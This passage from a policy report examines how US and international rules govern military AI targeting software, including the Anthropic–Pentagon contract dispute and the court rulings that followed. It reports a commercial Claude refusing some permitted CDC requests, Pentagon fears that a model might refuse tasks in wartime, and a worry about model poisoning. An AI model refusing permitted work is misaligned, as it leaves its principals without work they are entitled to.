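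Bo also applies the duty to decision-support systems. Staff choose which data such a system uses, and the software can flag old records and prompt further checks. Bo argues that setting the system up to use outdated data is itself a failure to take feasible precautions, as is accepting a recommendation without comparing it with another source. The argument is conditional because information about how staff had set up the Maven Smart System (MSS) for this target isn't public.

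If Bo is right, better software raises the legal standard. Before computers could compare images, an army could reasonably say it had no time to re-examine 1,000 sites. That excuse is weaker for a command that can get the comparison on request.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the requirement covers software that only recommends targets.

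The duty to verify binds everyone, but enforcement is weak. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. US rules require the military to investigate credible reports of violations, so it investigates itself. The UN mission that reported on Minab in September can publish its findings but can't punish anyone.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

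The directive covers weapon systems, including some functions that help their operators find targets, but largely leaves out software that provides intelligence. A missile that picks its own target needs a special review by senior officials. A program that marks a launcher on a map and waits for an officer to nominate it normally doesn't, although the same false detection could lead to the same strike. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), but a rule that a person must choose the target doesn't specify what that person has to check. The article argues that Maven now lets staff move through the process faster than they can validate its steps.

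CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring MSS under the directive's testing rules. That definition might also include the weather overlay and the base map, so the Pentagon would have to say which errors matter enough to justify a full review.

The directive is also easy to waive, because the deputy defense secretary can skip most of the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no program had ever been required to go through the review, though later statements were more ambiguous.

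On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a statement from the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that removing people from these decisions would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war.

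Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends the smaller change of clarifying the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public.

### AI principles and the 2026 strategy

Unlike the weapons directive, the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 clearly cover intelligence software. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that each system has a well-defined use and that the Pentagon tests its safety and effectiveness for that use throughout its life. By that standard, software tested at finding launchers in deserts needs another test before a unit uses it in wooded hills. But the principles set no pass mark, and there is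 no set penalty for ignoring them.

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a new AI strategy that prioritizes speed. In the section on responsible AI, the department promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Under the strategy, the Pentagon's AI office must arrange for new commercial models to reach staff within 30 days of public release, and staff must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, which may not always behave as intended.

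The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless it is in a statute. The board can therefore waive a testing rule that slows delivery if the rule exists only in a directive or a set of principles.

The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of weapons and other major systems, to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He called the work he was cutting redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own tests, but they also want the systems they are testing, and the smaller central office has less capacity to question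 their results.

### The civilian-harm program

In 2022 the Pentagon began Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, a program to reduce civilian deaths. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, ProPublica, 2026) reports that before an attack, planners were to map civilians' locations in real time and analyze the risks to them in depth. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence employed experts, including Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, although Congress had written the center into law.

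Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of them had helped build the program, so they had reason to favor it. It also ended before it was fully in use, so nobody can compare civilian deaths with and without it. But a map of where civilians were is the kind of information that planners lacked at Minab, and Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon review mentions cuts to civilian-protection staff.

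The administration has presented its wider changes as a return to "lethality". Officials told Allam that it had also lowered the rank needed to authorize lethal force, widened the categories of targets and fired inspectors general. Those changes would make it hard to measure the effect of ending the program, even with complete records of civilian deaths.

### International declarations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is the text that deals most directly with trust in AI. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve AI, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it,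 but China and Russia have not.

Support for such texts has weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and they have not yet agreed on a treaty. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets. They mostly don't cover software that leaves the decision to an officer, even if the officer has very little time to decide.

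NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and reducing bias. Its definition of reliability is close to the Pentagon's: systems should be tested within their stated uses throughout their life. NATO's version of MSS should meet these principles, but NATO members have published no error rates that would let outsiders judge whether it does.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk civilian systems to meet accuracy standards and to help users stay aware of automation bias. If a company sells the same object detector to a French police force and the French army, the Act can apply to the police sale but not to the army sale.

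| Text | Whom it binds | Intelligence software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | All states at war | Covered when it informs an attack | Mainly each state's own military and courts |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Largely outside | Pentagon officials, who can waive the review |
| Pentagon AI principles | The Pentagon | Covered | Pentagon offices |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Covered | Nobody outside each government |
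| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Mostly outside | Nobody yet |
| NATO principles | Members, politically | Covered | Members, with advice from a NATO board |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of civilian AI | Outside if exclusively military | National regulators and the European Commission, for civilian uses |

### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how a military uses its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this. By January 2026 the company's terms let the Pentagon use its model Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most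 of its other limits but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how much harm a mistake could do. The company also argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Neither limit in the contract appears to have barred officers from using Claude to compile a list of targets that people would then approve. But according to Washington Technology, one Anthropic official worried mainly that the company had not validated Claude's reliability in compiling such lists.

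Accounts differ on whether Claude did this work in the war with Iran. Amodei said in June that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, according to The Next Web (2026). The company couldn't view the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its terms by technical means.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, by comparing its responses with earlier results and with people's responses. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these tests. No public account shows whether the tests included target lists. A former senior official told Washington Technology that AI companies can't give units enough support to learn when the tools work, and guessed that each company had one or two people on site at most.

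The Pentagon's case was also about reliability, in the sense of whether a model will follow orders during an operation. A refusal can also lead to deaths. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. On a podcast, he said he worried that a rogue developer could poison a model.

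In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement supporting the Pentagon, that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut its evidence. A new version could behave differently, but the Pentagon can test it first and keep the old one in the meantime. A sudden shutdown by the company is therefore unlikely, but the model could still refuse a task because of its training, and testers would have to look for that.

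### Two courts, two answers

In March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. One law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under that law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government no longer relied on the claim of a back door, and that it accepted Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

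The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. It held that Anthropic's training of each new version could count as such manipulation, because the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever.

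Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and subversion and that Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

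Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

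Neither ruling settled whether Claude, or any other language model, is accurate enough to help choose targets. At a hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, which is a reason to test all of them.

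The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its forces fight. But it can reject a supplier's veto and still ask for the supplier's test results. A contract could allow every lawful use and also require the supplier to name the tasks for which it has not validated its model. If those tasks included producing target lists, an officer would know to check that output more carefully.

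### Congress and the auditors

Congress can make rules that the Barrier Removal Board can't waive, but it has mostly asked for information about weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. An officer's use of MSS to choose a target for a piloted aircraft would not normally appear in those reports.

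The act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to covering intelligence software. It orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and, by June 2027, to produce a common framework for those assessments. The framework is to cover performance and testing, but the Pentagon will write it and apply it to itself.

In 2026 a Senate committee went further and approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, though in July their path through the full Congress was uncertain. The House committee's version of the defense bill is less detailed and tells the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version would be much easier to satisfy because it would require the Pentagon only to consider testing, not to carry it out.

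Public audits have examined management more than accuracy, and none has measured how often Project Maven's detections are right. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the project's contracts in 2022. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's effort to connect its sensors and commands, of which MSS is now a central part. CSIS reports that the GAO found the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort, did not track progress toward concrete goals and had limited awareness of lessons from experiments.

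### Would binding rules help less constrained rivals?

Michael defended the 2026 strategy by saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The argument is that US forces will fight with older tools if they spend a month testing a new model while China or Russia can use it at once. Declarations that neither rival has joined would then restrain only the countries that comply with them.

Whether delaying a new model for testing reduces errors depends on how often new models turn out worse than the old one. Suppose the old version gives 10 false alerts in every 100, and the new one usually gives 8 but occasionally fails in local terrain and gives 30. Suppose also that a month's test always catches such a failure. Keeping the old version in use during that month means 2 more false alerts per 100 if the new version is good, and 20 fewer if it is bad. In this example, testing reduces errors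 if more than one new version in 11 is bad. The drops in performance recorded when Maven models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines suggest that failure in new places is a real risk, but nobody has published how often new versions fail.

Rules, like checks, can differ by type of target. For example, requiring staff to confirm a building's current use would not slow the response to an incoming missile.

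Little is known about how rivals test military AI. China's rules are mostly secret, so the claim that its forces move faster with fewer checks is an assumption. If it is true, Chinese commanders also know less about when their software fails. An army that attacks decoys because nobody tested its detector wastes missiles and damages its reputation.

Secrecy is a better objection to some rules. If the Pentagon published how often its detectors find targets in snow or under camouflage, an enemy would learn where to hide. The Pentagon could give those figures to congressional committees and auditors in classified form, as it already does with other weaknesses, and publish only whether each system has passed an independent test for its stated use.
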